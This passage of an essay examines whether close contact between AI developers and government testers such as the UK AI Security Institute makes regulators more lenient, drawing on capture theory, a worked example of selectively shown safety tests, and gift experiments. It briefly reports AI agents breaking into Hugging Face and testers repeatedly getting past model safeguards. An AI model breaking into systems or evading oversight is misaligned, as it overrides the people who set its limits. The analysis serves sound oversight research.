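# How regular contact with AI developers affects regulators' judgement of acceptable risk

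## Who meets whom, and what judging a risk acceptable involves

Governments depend on AI developers for much of what they know about the most capable AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give public testing bodies early access to new models, and the officials who run the tests talk with the companies' safety staff every week. Regulators of banks, aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants have long had similarly close contact with the firms they oversee, and scholars of regulation have long disagreed about its effect. Regular contact may give officials a more accurate picture of a danger, but it may also make them more willing to tolerate it. For AI, the question is which of these effects occurs, in which officials, and under what conditions.

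### A test and a letter

In spring 2026 Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, examine its model Claude Mythos Preview before release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended target.

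On 15 April two ministers wrote to British business leaders about the result. Their letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), said that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before, and that AISI now thought such capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The ministers asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, obtain a government-backed security certificate and sign up for official warnings. They left out the caveat about missing defenders.

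To get from the test results to that advice, somebody in government had to make two separate judgements. One is a risk estimate (*r*), a belief about how likely and how severe a harm is. The other is a risk tolerance (*t*), the level of estimated risk above which an official would object by refusing, delaying or attaching conditions.

Suppose an official estimates a 4% chance that a new model will enable a serious attack on a hospital network within a year, and would ask for a delay at anything above 2%. After three months of meetings with the developer, the official drops the objection. The developer's engineers may have shown how their monitoring works, lowering the official's estimate to 1%. Or the estimate may still be 4%, but the official now accepts a risk of up to 5% in exchange for a useful product. The memo to the minister could be identical in both cases. To distinguish them, someone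 would have to ask the official for both the estimated risk and the highest acceptable risk, before and after the meetings.

Neither kind of change is good or bad in itself. An official may lower their estimate of a risk because they saw strong evidence, or because the developer chose which evidence to show them. They may come to tolerate more risk for a good reason (AISI points out that the same cyber skills also help defenders), or because they have grown to like the developer's staff and dislike causing them trouble. Officials can also raise their estimates or become less tolerant of risk.

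An official's tolerance of a risk can also shift because they start judging it by a different standard. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government announced that the time testers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. These results give an official good reason to relax if the standard is whether companies are improving, but little reason if it is whether a determined attacker can get through.

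### The channels

Pre-release testing probably brings government and AI developers into their closest contact. The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. In May 2026, when CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, and that developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Government evaluators therefore see things the public never does, with the developer's consent.

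Testing leads to technical meetings because AISI passes its findings to the developers, who can then strengthen their safeguards before wider release (Eastern Eye, *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that the institute was "in daily conversation with industry partners" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The same committee had asked AISI for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a confirmation, as its chair complained in a letter to de Zoete (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). One delay proves little, but an official's sense of what is normal presumably depends on who else the official hears from.

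Advisory panels put outside experts alongside officials. The EU's 2024 AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model, and the panel's members must be independent of AI providers. The closest new American body is a task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that it will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and others. TechRadar's *Yes, we will make that change* reports that it has 120 days to produce recommendations.

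Staff also move between AI developers and government. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and the AI Security Institute advertises its technical staff's experience in leading industry laboratories. Many of the recruits took a pay cut to join, according to a September 2026 opinion column in Mint. Others move from government to developers, or try to hold roles in both. Matt Clifford took a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a British public agency that funds research. Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, asked the government what conflict-of-interest assessment had preceded its consent, and Byrne asked whether it would review its rules on such moves. In Washington, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days because of a link to industry, although he had given up his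 Anthropic equity to take the post. White House officials were worried about his ties to the company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

Officials also read reports by third-party evaluators, non-government organisations that assess a developer's models or safety practices. This gives officials only second-hand contact with the developer, since it is the evaluator who deals with the company, sometimes from a desk inside it. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, from February 2025, describes an arrangement in which Scale and the American institute would design tests together, and each developer would choose whether to take them and whether to let the government see the results.

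### Who can compel, and who decides

In Britain the developer makes the final decision on release. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said that it was "not a regulator", that it was not responsible for release decisions, and that it would not certify any system as safe. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains that British regulators police particular uses of AI under existing law, but that successive governments have held back from regulating the development of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones). AISI's access depends on voluntary agreements, so developers can leave it out, as Anthropic did with one model in September 2026.

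The US federal position is similar on paper. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles the classified side. Under the June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to other trusted partners. The order rules out reading this scheme as a mandatory licence. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which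 models meet it, with no outside check on errors.

It is less clear how voluntary this is in practice, and TechTarget raises that doubt about companies that sell to federal agencies or bid for government contracts. Federal officials can also sometimes compel developers, but through powers that Congress did not design for judging AI risk. In June 2026 they imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

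The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, require changes, and as a last resort restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can fine developers that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act as adopted, these enforcement powers start in August 2026. Developers don't need a licence to release a model, so they decide when to release it, and the Commission can intervene afterwards.

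Leniency would be much harder to see in a British or American AI official than in a bank inspector. A lenient bank inspector still issues a grade or a penalty that others can check. The AI official mostly decides how strongly to word a finding, whether to take it to a minister, and whether to recommend a law.

### Capture, dependence and leniency

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The crude methods are bribes and promises of jobs. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and relationships, and could plausibly develop between regulators and AI developers who trained in the same laboratories and worry about the same dangers. In information capture, an industry controls a regulator's decisions through the volume, cost or selection of the information the regulator receives.

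Information dependence is the weaker and far more common condition in which a regulator relies on a firm for the facts it needs to judge that firm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. OpenAI later wrote, citing retrospective testing, that the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the incident. An official who wants to check that claim needs OpenAI's models, logs and staff time. The dependence is partly mutual, because government testers have national security information that the laboratories lack, as CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes.

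Leniency is a milder finding or decision than a comparable official would reach on the same facts, or than a stated benchmark would support. The term doesn't imply a particular cause, since an official may be lenient because of overwork, ignorance or instructions. CAISI's published mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and the executive order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation. A CAISI evaluator who takes a relaxed view may simply be following an elected president's tolerance for risk. Calling that capture would require showing that the industry's influence produced the mandate and that the mandate harms the public.

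For the same reason, a decision that pleases a developer does not prove capture. The model may really be safe enough. Proving capture requires showing that the decision differs from the one a well-informed, independent official would have reached on the same facts. Decisions that displease a developer or express alarm don't prove independence either. The ministers' letter about Mythos expressed alarm, but Anthropic had itself restricted the model because of its cyber capabilities, so the government's alarm was in line with the developer's own. AISI ran its own tests, which is some evidence of independence, but the case is not evidence of what AISI would do if its results contradicted a company that was confident its model was safe.

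The awkward part is that the benchmark official barely exists. Someone who has never dealt with the developers is independent but probably ill-informed, because so much of the relevant knowledge is soft information, the kind that people gain by talking and observing and that never reaches a written report. Someone who has dealt with them for years is informed, and no longer a clean comparison. Researchers have to approximate, and their approximations differ in how directly they bear on AI:

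- Inspection records from other industries come closest to measuring leniency, because several inspectors may judge the same plant under the same rules. They bear on AI indirectly. Those inspectors apply written standards with legal force, and most AI officials have neither the standards nor the force.
- Experiments can vary one thing, such as a gift or a past acquaintance, while holding the facts fixed, so they are good at isolating causes. The contact in them is usually brief and the stakes low, and the participants are seldom officials of any kind.
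- Case histories let investigators follow a relationship through memos and testimony. Most people choose a case because something went wrong, so it can show how judgement fails without showing how often.
- Theory predicts which way contact should push an official under stated assumptions. Whether AI officials meet the assumptions is a separate matter.
- Interviews and surveys reach the right people. They rely on what officials notice about themselves, and an official whose tolerance has drifted may be the last to know.
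- The public record of AISI and CAISSI concerns the right institutions and real models. It has no comparison group, since no second institute has had the same access without the same relationships, and parts of it are missing. The White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 and had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

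## What theories of regulation predict about repeated contact

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. Olney thought the supervision was almost entirely nominal but satisfied the public's demand for it. He also expected that the older the commission became, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things".

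Scholars have often cited this letter as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that the letter shows only what one interested observer predicted. Olney also didn't explain why a commission would grow friendlier. Later theorists proposed several mechanisms, which lead to different predictions about which officials will become lenient and when.

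### Votes, favours and silence

Contact hardly matters in the best-known theory of regulation. The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry, as a rule, acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. A favourable rule may be worth a great deal to a few firms while costing each voter very little, so the firms organise and the voters don't bother to find out about it. The industry supplies the votes and resources that political parties need.

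Stigler's main evidence was the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three variables explained about half of the variation between states' limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. His results on occupational licensing were weaker, and he admitted that they were not robust. A retrospective in ProMarket criticizes Stigler's phrase "as a rule" as an overclaim. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

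In Stigler's theory, a commissioner favours the railroads because of who supports the commission politically, so a newcomer would do the same on their first day. Stigler thought it was useless to preach to commissioners. Getting different decisions would require changing the commission's political support and no longer rewarding commissioners for services to the industry. His theory works well as a null hypothesis because it predicts leniency regardless of friendship or length of service.

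Contact has a larger role in the model in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), which has three parties: Congress, an agency and a monopoly firm. The firm knows whether its technology is cheap or expensive to run, but Congress doesn't. A low-cost firm can pass itself off as a high-cost one, so an uninformed Congress leaves it some extra profit. The agency investigates and either learns the truth, which it can prove to Congress, or learns nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it learned and claim to have found nothing.

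So the agency can only sell its silence. The firm gains from that silence only if the technology is cheap, because silence then protects its extra profit, and it will pay up to the amount of that profit. Laffont and Tirole say that outright bribes are uncommon, and they list other rewards, including the hope of a later job, personal relationships, and the industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public.

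These payments are inefficient, because a favour worth $1 to the official costs the firm more than $1. Call that cost $(1 + λ). Congress can prevent the deal by paying the agency a bonus for disclosure, and the bonus has to satisfy:

(1 + λ) × bonus ≥ value of silence to the firm

If silence is worth $1 million, a bonus of $200,000 is enough when λ is 4, but Congress has to pay $500,000 when λ is 1. Repeated contact plausibly lowers λ, because people who know each other well can do each other favours that are cheap and hard for outsiders to spot. Laffont and Tirole mention that the US defence sector alone had 820 committees of officials and company representatives in 1979, most of which met in private.

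Congress can also make the firm's profit depend less on what the agency reports, so that the firm has less to gain from a corrupt deal. But this also gives the firm less reason to cut its costs, and the public bears the expense. Under the best rules in the model, no corrupt deal takes place, but the threat of one still makes regulation worse. Finding no evidence of favours therefore would not show that the threat was absent.

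The model is about the costs of a monopoly rather than the safety of a product, so it applies to AI only by analogy. The analogy predicts that a tester who has been won over would find a dangerous capability and report that the tests were inconclusive, rather than invent a reassuring result. The published findings would all be true, but some bad ones would be missing.

A firm that wants to buy regulators' silence over many years also has to make its promises believable. *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) argues that a well-paid job does this better than a bribe, because everyone at the agency can see which former colleagues the firm hired, while a bribe has to stay hidden. In the paper's model, letting officials take industry jobs depending on what they reported is usually more efficient than banning such moves outright.

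### Coming to think like the firm

James Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, thinks these theories overlook how regulators form their views. The theories assume that regulators either pursue their own material interest or act on policy views they consciously hold. But regulators' work exposes them to some people far more than others, and this contact may shape their views.

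One of his cases began in 1992, when Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on credit cards. During the case, the bank's main federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank would only have to follow the law of South Dakota, where it had put its credit card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won. In 2003 the same office proposed overriding more state laws and received over 2,700 comment letters. Most of the individually written letters opposed the plan, but the office kept the core of it.

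This can happen without corruption. One could argue in good faith that banks would offer cheaper credit if they didn't have to follow fifty sets of rules on fees. Kwak concedes that it is hard to show that financial deregulation was clearly against the public interest, given what people could know at the time. He wants to explain why regulators kept finding the banks' arguments more convincing.

Under cultural capture, an official may think of a developer's engineers as colleagues and of campaigners as outsiders, and so apply a tougher standard to the campaigners' evidence. They may also assume that the people with the most impressive careers are probably right, or want to avoid an awkward conversation with someone they meet regularly. All of this can happen without the official noticing. Kwak quotes the economist Willem Buiter, who wrote that officials absorb an industry's aims and its perception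 of reality "as if by osmosis". He also quotes Adair Turner, then Britain's chief financial regulator, who described supervisors as "problem solving with the institution" when they should have been enforcing the rules.

Turner's description seems especially relevant to AI, where government testers and company safety teams spend much of their time fixing safeguards together. This work probably makes models safer, but it may also shift an official's attention from whether a model should be released to what still needs fixing before its release. That could lower the official's estimate of the risk, raise their tolerance for it, or both.

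The main difficulty is telling cultural capture apart from ordinary conviction, which Kwak (2013), in the blog post *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, calls the hard part of writing his paper. An official who has always believed that AI's benefits outweigh its dangers will be lenient before meeting any developer. If contact is the cause, the leniency should appear after the meetings begin and be strongest towards the firms the official meets.

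Lawrence Baxter, in *An Academic Perspective from the United States*, raises the possibility that regulators and bankers who are "chums" treat each other better than they treat strangers. But elsewhere Baxter suspects that the close relationship between large banks and their regulators involves something much more complicated than capture.

### Ten tests, four of them shown

An official can also be misled without liking anyone at the firm. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) points out that nothing in American administrative law filters the information that reaches an agency, and that companies and other participants have every incentive to send too much. In a later version, Wagner (2011) says the resulting decisions become obscure to everyone except the best-informed insiders.

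Contact with a firm's engineers could help or harm an official's judgement. A meeting may show the official which twenty pages of the firm's documents matter. But meetings may also become the only way the official can make sense of the other two thousand pages, in which case the official relies on the firm to interpret the evidence about itself.

Wagner is mostly concerned with the volume of information regulators receive. The British and American government testing bodies don't make binding rules, so they don't have to work through many formal submissions. The selection of evidence is probably the greater danger for them. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) presents a formal model of capture through the transmission of information, but a small calculation is enough to show how selection works.

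Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A safe model passes a safety test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 50% of the time. The developer runs ten tests, and the model passes six and fails four. The developer shows officials four of the passing results.

To update on evidence, an official multiplies the prior odds that the model is unsafe (20 to 80, or 0.25) by how much likelier the evidence is from an unsafe model than from a safe one. Imagine three officials who know different things:

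- **The trusting official** thinks the four clean tests were the only ones. The new odds are 0.25 × (0.5 / 0.9)⁴, or about 0.024, which is a probability of 2.3%.
- **The wary official** knows that the developer picked four clean results out of ten tests. That only reveals that at least four came out clean. A safe model would almost always manage this, and an unsafe one would manage it 83% of the time. The odds are 0.25 × 0.83, or about 0.21, which is a probability of 17%.
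- **The fully informed official** sees all ten results. The odds are 0.25 × (0.5 / 0.9)⁶ × (0.5 / 0.1)⁴, or about 4.6, which is a probability of 82%.

The estimates differ so much because the developer left out the failed tests, which held most of the evidence. A failed test is far more informative than a clean one because an unsafe model is five times as likely as a safe one to fail, whereas a safe model is only 1.8 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass.

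The wary official reaches 17% by assuming that the developer would have shown four clean results however many more it had (perhaps because the form had space for four). If the official believed that the developer always shows every clean result, then four would mean that the other six had failed, and the estimate would rise above 99%. The estimate also depends on the number of tests. If the developer had picked its four clean results from twenty tests, the wary official would have learned almost nothing and stayed at 20%.

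It also matters a lot who chooses the results. If an official had chosen four of the ten at random and all four were clean, 2.3% would have been the correct estimate. But four of the ten were failures, so a random draw of four would be all clean only 7% of the time. The most likely draw contains two failures, which would put the estimate at 66%. An official who can't see all the results can still get most of the benefit of seeing them all by choosing which ones to look at.

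Now bring in risk tolerance. If all three officials object to anything above 5%, only the trusting one accepts the model. If the tolerance rises to 20%, the wary official accepts it as well:

| Official | Estimated risk | Tolerance of 5% | Tolerance of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 2.3% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Wary | 17% | Objects | Accepts |
| Fully informed | 82% | Objects | Objects |

The wary official's belief about the model is the same in both columns.

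At a tolerance of 20%, this official would have accepted the model without any tests, since the prior risk was already 20%. The developer has little reason to run informative tests, because the results could only hurt the model's chances of approval. A change in tolerance can therefore worsen the evidence officials get next time and make their later estimates less accurate.

In this example, contact could be good or bad. Over several months of meetings, the trusting official might learn that there were ten tests, or get access to all ten results, and either would make them stricter. The same meetings might instead persuade the wary official that 5% is an unreasonable standard for such a useful product.

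### Officials who learn

The main opposing theory is based on the idea that contact can inform officials. Daniel Carpenter set out a version of it in a 2004 article, *Protection without Capture*, which models product approval by a regulator that responds to politics and learns as it goes. Carpenter and Moss cite the article as a mathematical demonstration that Stigler was wrong to think researchers could work out the real purpose of a regulation by looking at who gains from it. A regulator that is only trying to learn may also end up favouring some firms.

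Using the numbers from the last example, suppose an official has watched one developer for years, has seen its internal results hold up, and puts the chance that its next model is unsafe at 10%. For a newcomer's model, the official starts at 20%. The official applies the same test and the same 5% tolerance to both, and sees every result. The established developer needs two clean tests in a row to get below 5%, while the newcomer needs three. A researcher looking at the approvals would find that the familiar firm gets through on less evidence and might call that favouritism, even though the official only used what they knew.

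Some of what officials learn through contact will be soft information, such as which engineer raised a concern that never reached the final report. If this theory is right, officials with better access should approve fewer dangerous models and hold up fewer safe ones. Their decisions could become more lenient or stricter on average, depending on whether they were too worried or too relaxed to begin with.

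However, officials learn to judge risk better from repeated contact only under certain conditions. They must eventually find out whether their estimates were right, but a serious case of AI misuse may come to light long after release, or never be traced to a particular model. The firm must not control which results they see. They also need more than frequent meetings, since an official may learn more from one afternoon with the raw test logs than from ten presentations by the developer. Where these conditions are not met, officials can become more confident each year without becoming more accurate.

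### Cooperation with sanctions behind it

In a 1991 article on tripartism and their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite accept that close contact makes both good regulation and capture possible. They aim to keep the benefits of contact while limiting capture.

Some theories of regulation treat it as a repeated game. In a single encounter, a firm may do best by evading the rules, and an inspector who expects this may do best by going straight to punishment. Both would be better off if the firm complied in good faith and the inspector helped it do so. If they will meet again, the inspector can make honest compliance the firm's better choice by starting out cooperative, punishing the firm when it cheats, and cooperating again when it reforms.

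The regulator's possible responses form a pyramid. Most regulation happens at the base, through persuasion. Warnings come next, then civil and criminal penalties, and finally the suspension or loss of the firm's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite expect persuasion to work better when everyone knows that the regulator can take harsher measures.

An inspector who has discretion and meets the same firm repeatedly is also well placed to strike a private deal with it. A proposed safeguard, called tripartism, adds a public-interest group as a third party. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at the negotiating table, and the same legal standing to act against the firm, so it can pursue violations the regulator lets go. Firms might capture the group too, so other groups must be able to compete for its place.

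Laffont and Tirole's model suggests that an opposing interest group may not offset a firm's influence over its regulator. When they add an environmental group that can also influence the agency, both sides want Congress uninformed. The firm wants to keep its extra profit. The environmentalists want less pollution, and an uninformed Congress orders less production. In the model, a stronger environmental group leaves the firm with more profit. The published version, Laffont and Tirole (1991), states the general result that an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation, meaning regulation in which the firm knows much more than its overseers.

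But this result assumes that the firm must keep producing. If the authorities can shut it down, a stronger environmental group may well hurt the firm. The result also assumes that the group applies pressure but supplies no information. Laffont and Tirole note that organised consumers may improve welfare if they supply information and monitor the agency. *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988), a companion paper on regulatory institutions, goes further by modelling advocacy groups as watchdogs that can use a public hearing to change a proposed rule when the regulator has sided with the industry. This is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's idea, and it suggests that a third party's access to information matters more than its ability to lobby.

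For AI, neither Britain nor the US federal government has the enforcement pyramid or the kind of third party that tripartism requires. Their testing bodies can persuade developers but can't impose sanctions of their own, so a developer that stops cooperating loses mainly goodwill. The EU's AI Office can escalate to stronger sanctions, including fines and withdrawal of a model from the market. Third-party evaluators don't fill the role that Ayres and Braithwaite describe, because they generally depend on the developer's permission and can't take the developer to court.

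Some writers on AI prefer not to concentrate this much contact in one agency. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies Stigler's argument to AI and expects large technology firms to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rely mostly on general law, such as liability for harm, which the courts develop case by case. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central government regulator is a poor choice, partly for reasons of political economy. He proposes that several government-authorised private bodies certify developers who opt in, and that those developers get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

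But competition between overseers can also make them lenient. According to Kwak, the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking agency, seems to have used the promise of lax regulation to attract banks that would pay it fees. The risk under Ball's proposal would depend largely on whether its safeguards against such a race to the bottom worked.

### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss think that people diagnose capture far too easily. They compare it to a murder inquiry. If neighbours heard a father and son arguing a few days before the father was killed, the police should take an interest in the son, but the argument wouldn't be enough to convict him. To show capture, they want three things:

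1. A model of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong.
2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Action by the industry, intended to produce the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

They also define capture as something that happens consistently or repeatedly, so one bad decision doesn't count.

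In the example of the developer with ten tests, the first element would be present if Parliament had said that no model with more than a 5% risk should be released. The second would be present if the trusting official then approved a string of models that the full results would have ruled out. Internal messages showing that the developer hid failures to get approval would establish the third. This case would be hard to discover, but fairly easy to prove once the messages came to light.

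Capture is much harder to show in the case of the wary official whose tolerance rose to 20%. Someone would have to defend 5% as the right standard, when reasonable people might prefer 2% or 10%. They would also have to show that the developer set out to change the official's mind. If the official simply became comfortable after a year of pleasant meetings, that is not capture under this definition, even if the public is worse off. Carpenter and Moss apply the same standard to cultural capture as to every other kind. They accept that they may miss some cases by requiring intent, but they think it is far more common to see capture where there is none.

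Carpenter and Moss give an example of that mistake involving a workplace rule on cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the rule once they had complied with it, and he inferred that they now liked it because it kept out new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that rules also persist because of inertia, the many obstacles to changing American law, or public support. They find proof of the industry's intent elusive even for airline regulation in the 1970s, the case they think comes closest to meeting their standard.

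Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a completely new system. Stigler worried about firms that use rules to keep out competitors, but Carpenter and Moss think the more pressing cases of recent decades involve "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. If contact with developers makes AI officials lenient, it would most likely take this form, with officials softening a warning or not making a recommendation.

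Asking which pattern of leniency and error each theory predicts is more useful than looking for proof of capture. An official's tolerance for risk can drift without anyone intending it, so a test for capture can miss some of the ways contact affects judgement.

### Where the predictions differ

| Theory | What contact changes | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Political support (Stigler) | Nothing by itself | New and experienced officials are equally lenient, and leniency follows the industry's political strength |
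| Hidden information (Laffont and Tirole) | The cost of doing an official a favour | Unfavourable findings go missing, especially when the firm has most to lose |
| Cultural capture (Kwak) | What officials believe and tolerate | Leniency grows with tenure and shared background, even with no job or favour in prospect |
| Information capture (Wagner) | How much officials rely on the firm to explain the evidence | Errors grow with the volume and complexity of what the firm submits |
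| Learning (Carpenter) | What officials know | Errors in both directions fall as access improves |
| Tripartism (Ayres and Braithwaite) | The scope for cooperation and for private deals | Contact helps where there are sanctions and an informed third party, and is riskier without them |

Several of these could be true at once, and researchers can't tell which by counting violations. Suppose that inspectors who have visited the same plant for five years report fewer violations than new inspectors do. They may have become friends with the managers, they may have learned which violations are harmless, or the plant may have become safer because of their advice. To separate these explanations, researchers need a later measure of harm, such as accidents, or a second inspector who looks at the same plant without knowing what the first one found.

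Rotating officials between firms gives some evidence about why they are lenient. Leniency that comes from friendships at one firm should fall when the official moves to another, while leniency that comes from identifying with the whole industry should continue. But the official's replacement also lacks their knowledge of the old firm, so a rise in reported violations there could mean that the new official is more independent or just less able to tell what matters. Studies of inspectors' tenure and of supervisors stationed in banks have tested some of these predictions.

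Officials' reactions to bad news may be the best evidence of whether learning explains their judgement. In the example above, one failed test multiplies the odds that a model is unsafe by five, whether the official has known the developer for three years or arrived last week. The experienced official may start from a lower estimate of those odds, and may sometimes know that a particular test was faulty. But if they keep discounting failures without such a reason, and don't discount similar failures at firms they know less well, learning can't explain the difference.

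## Experiments on gifts, familiarity and who pays the auditor

The effects of friendship and learning are hard to tell apart in an official's record, but experiments can help separate them. Researchers have tested whether people favour someone who gave them a small gift, whether they can judge fairly after working for one side, and whether auditors report more honestly when the firm they audit neither chooses nor pays them.

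### A token from a stranger

In *You Owe Me* (2017), Malmendier and Schmidt had students in Munich choose products on behalf of other students. The published study involved 740 undergraduates, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *You owe me* (2017). The details and figures below come from the 2012 working paper, which involved 356.

Malmendier and Schmidt randomly assigned the students to be decision makers, clients or producers. In each of 20 rounds, a decision maker chose between two producers' products for a client. Each product was a lottery. One might pay the client 5 or 11 tokens with equal probability, and the other 3 or 17. The decision maker earned 20 tokens either way and had instructions to choose what was best for the client. The producer whose product was chosen earned 16 tokens, and the other earned nothing. Before seeing the products, one producer received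 an extra token, which they could keep or pass on to the decision maker. If they passed it on, the decision maker received two tokens.

This design removed the ordinary reasons for returning a favour. The players were anonymous and changed partners every round. Producers never found out which product the decision maker had chosen, so they couldn't reward anyone later. Producers also decided whether to give a gift before seeing the products, so the decision maker couldn't infer anything about quality from it.

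In sessions without gifts, decision makers chose the potential giver's product, which was more often the worse of the two, 34% of the time. They chose it 68% of the time when the producer gave the gift, and 21% of the time when the producer could have given it but kept the token. Some of the givers' products paid the client 6 tokens less on average than the other product. None of the clients in the sessions without gifts wanted these products, but almost half of the decision makers who had received a gift chose them.

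Producers decided whether to give, so the 68% and the 21% don't come from randomly chosen groups. But across all rounds in which a gift was possible, decision makers chose the potential giver's product about 55% of the time, still well above 34%.

The decision makers seem to have known what they were doing. Without gifts, they picked the product the client preferred 92% of the time, so they could tell which was better. At the end, Malmendier and Schmidt paid them to estimate how often their choices had matched the clients' wishes, and on average the estimates were highly accurate (though they thought that gifts had swayed other people more). The gift probably made them more willing to act against the client's interests without changing what they believed about the products, much like an official who still estimates the risk at 4% but no longer objects to it.

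Decision makers were also less careful with other people's money. When they bought the product for themselves, the gift had a smaller effect, and it had none when the giver's product was much worse. An official who regulates AI is in the position of someone spending other people's money, since the public bears most of the harm from a bad decision.

Telling the client who had given what, and which product the decision maker had chosen, made little difference to the gift's effect. Limiting the size of gifts, another common rule, would not have helped either, because tripling the gift reduced its effect from 68% to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt think that people expect a producer to pass on a larger gift and so feel less grateful for it. Letting the client share profits with the decision maker did weaken the gift's effect, but clients offered this only 30% of the time. When clients could have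 offered a share and didn't, decision makers favoured the gift giver even more.

Small gifts can also influence professionals. *Hidden Persuaders*, a field experiment with sales agents at a multinational consumer products company, found that agents who opened a negotiation with a small gift brought in more than twice as much revenue on average.

Officials are rarely allowed to accept gifts from the companies they deal with. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably a favour such as early access to a model or a few hours of a senior engineer's time. The comparison is loose, because access also gives officials information, and Malmendier and Schmidt designed their gift to contain none. Still, the punishment for withheld gifts suggests that officials who have come to expect early access might judge a developer more harshly for withholding it, even if the model is no more dangerous.

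### Judging after taking a side

The decision makers in Munich probably kept an accurate view of the products. Taking a side may do more damage because it may change what people believe. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested this in two laboratory experiments, each with 112 people recruited through local newspapers and flyers on two Pittsburgh campuses.

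The participants worked in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a company and an adviser for each. Everyone read the same information. Each adviser first advised their client on the price, then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. This valuation was supposed to be as impartial as possible. Advisers earned an extra $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

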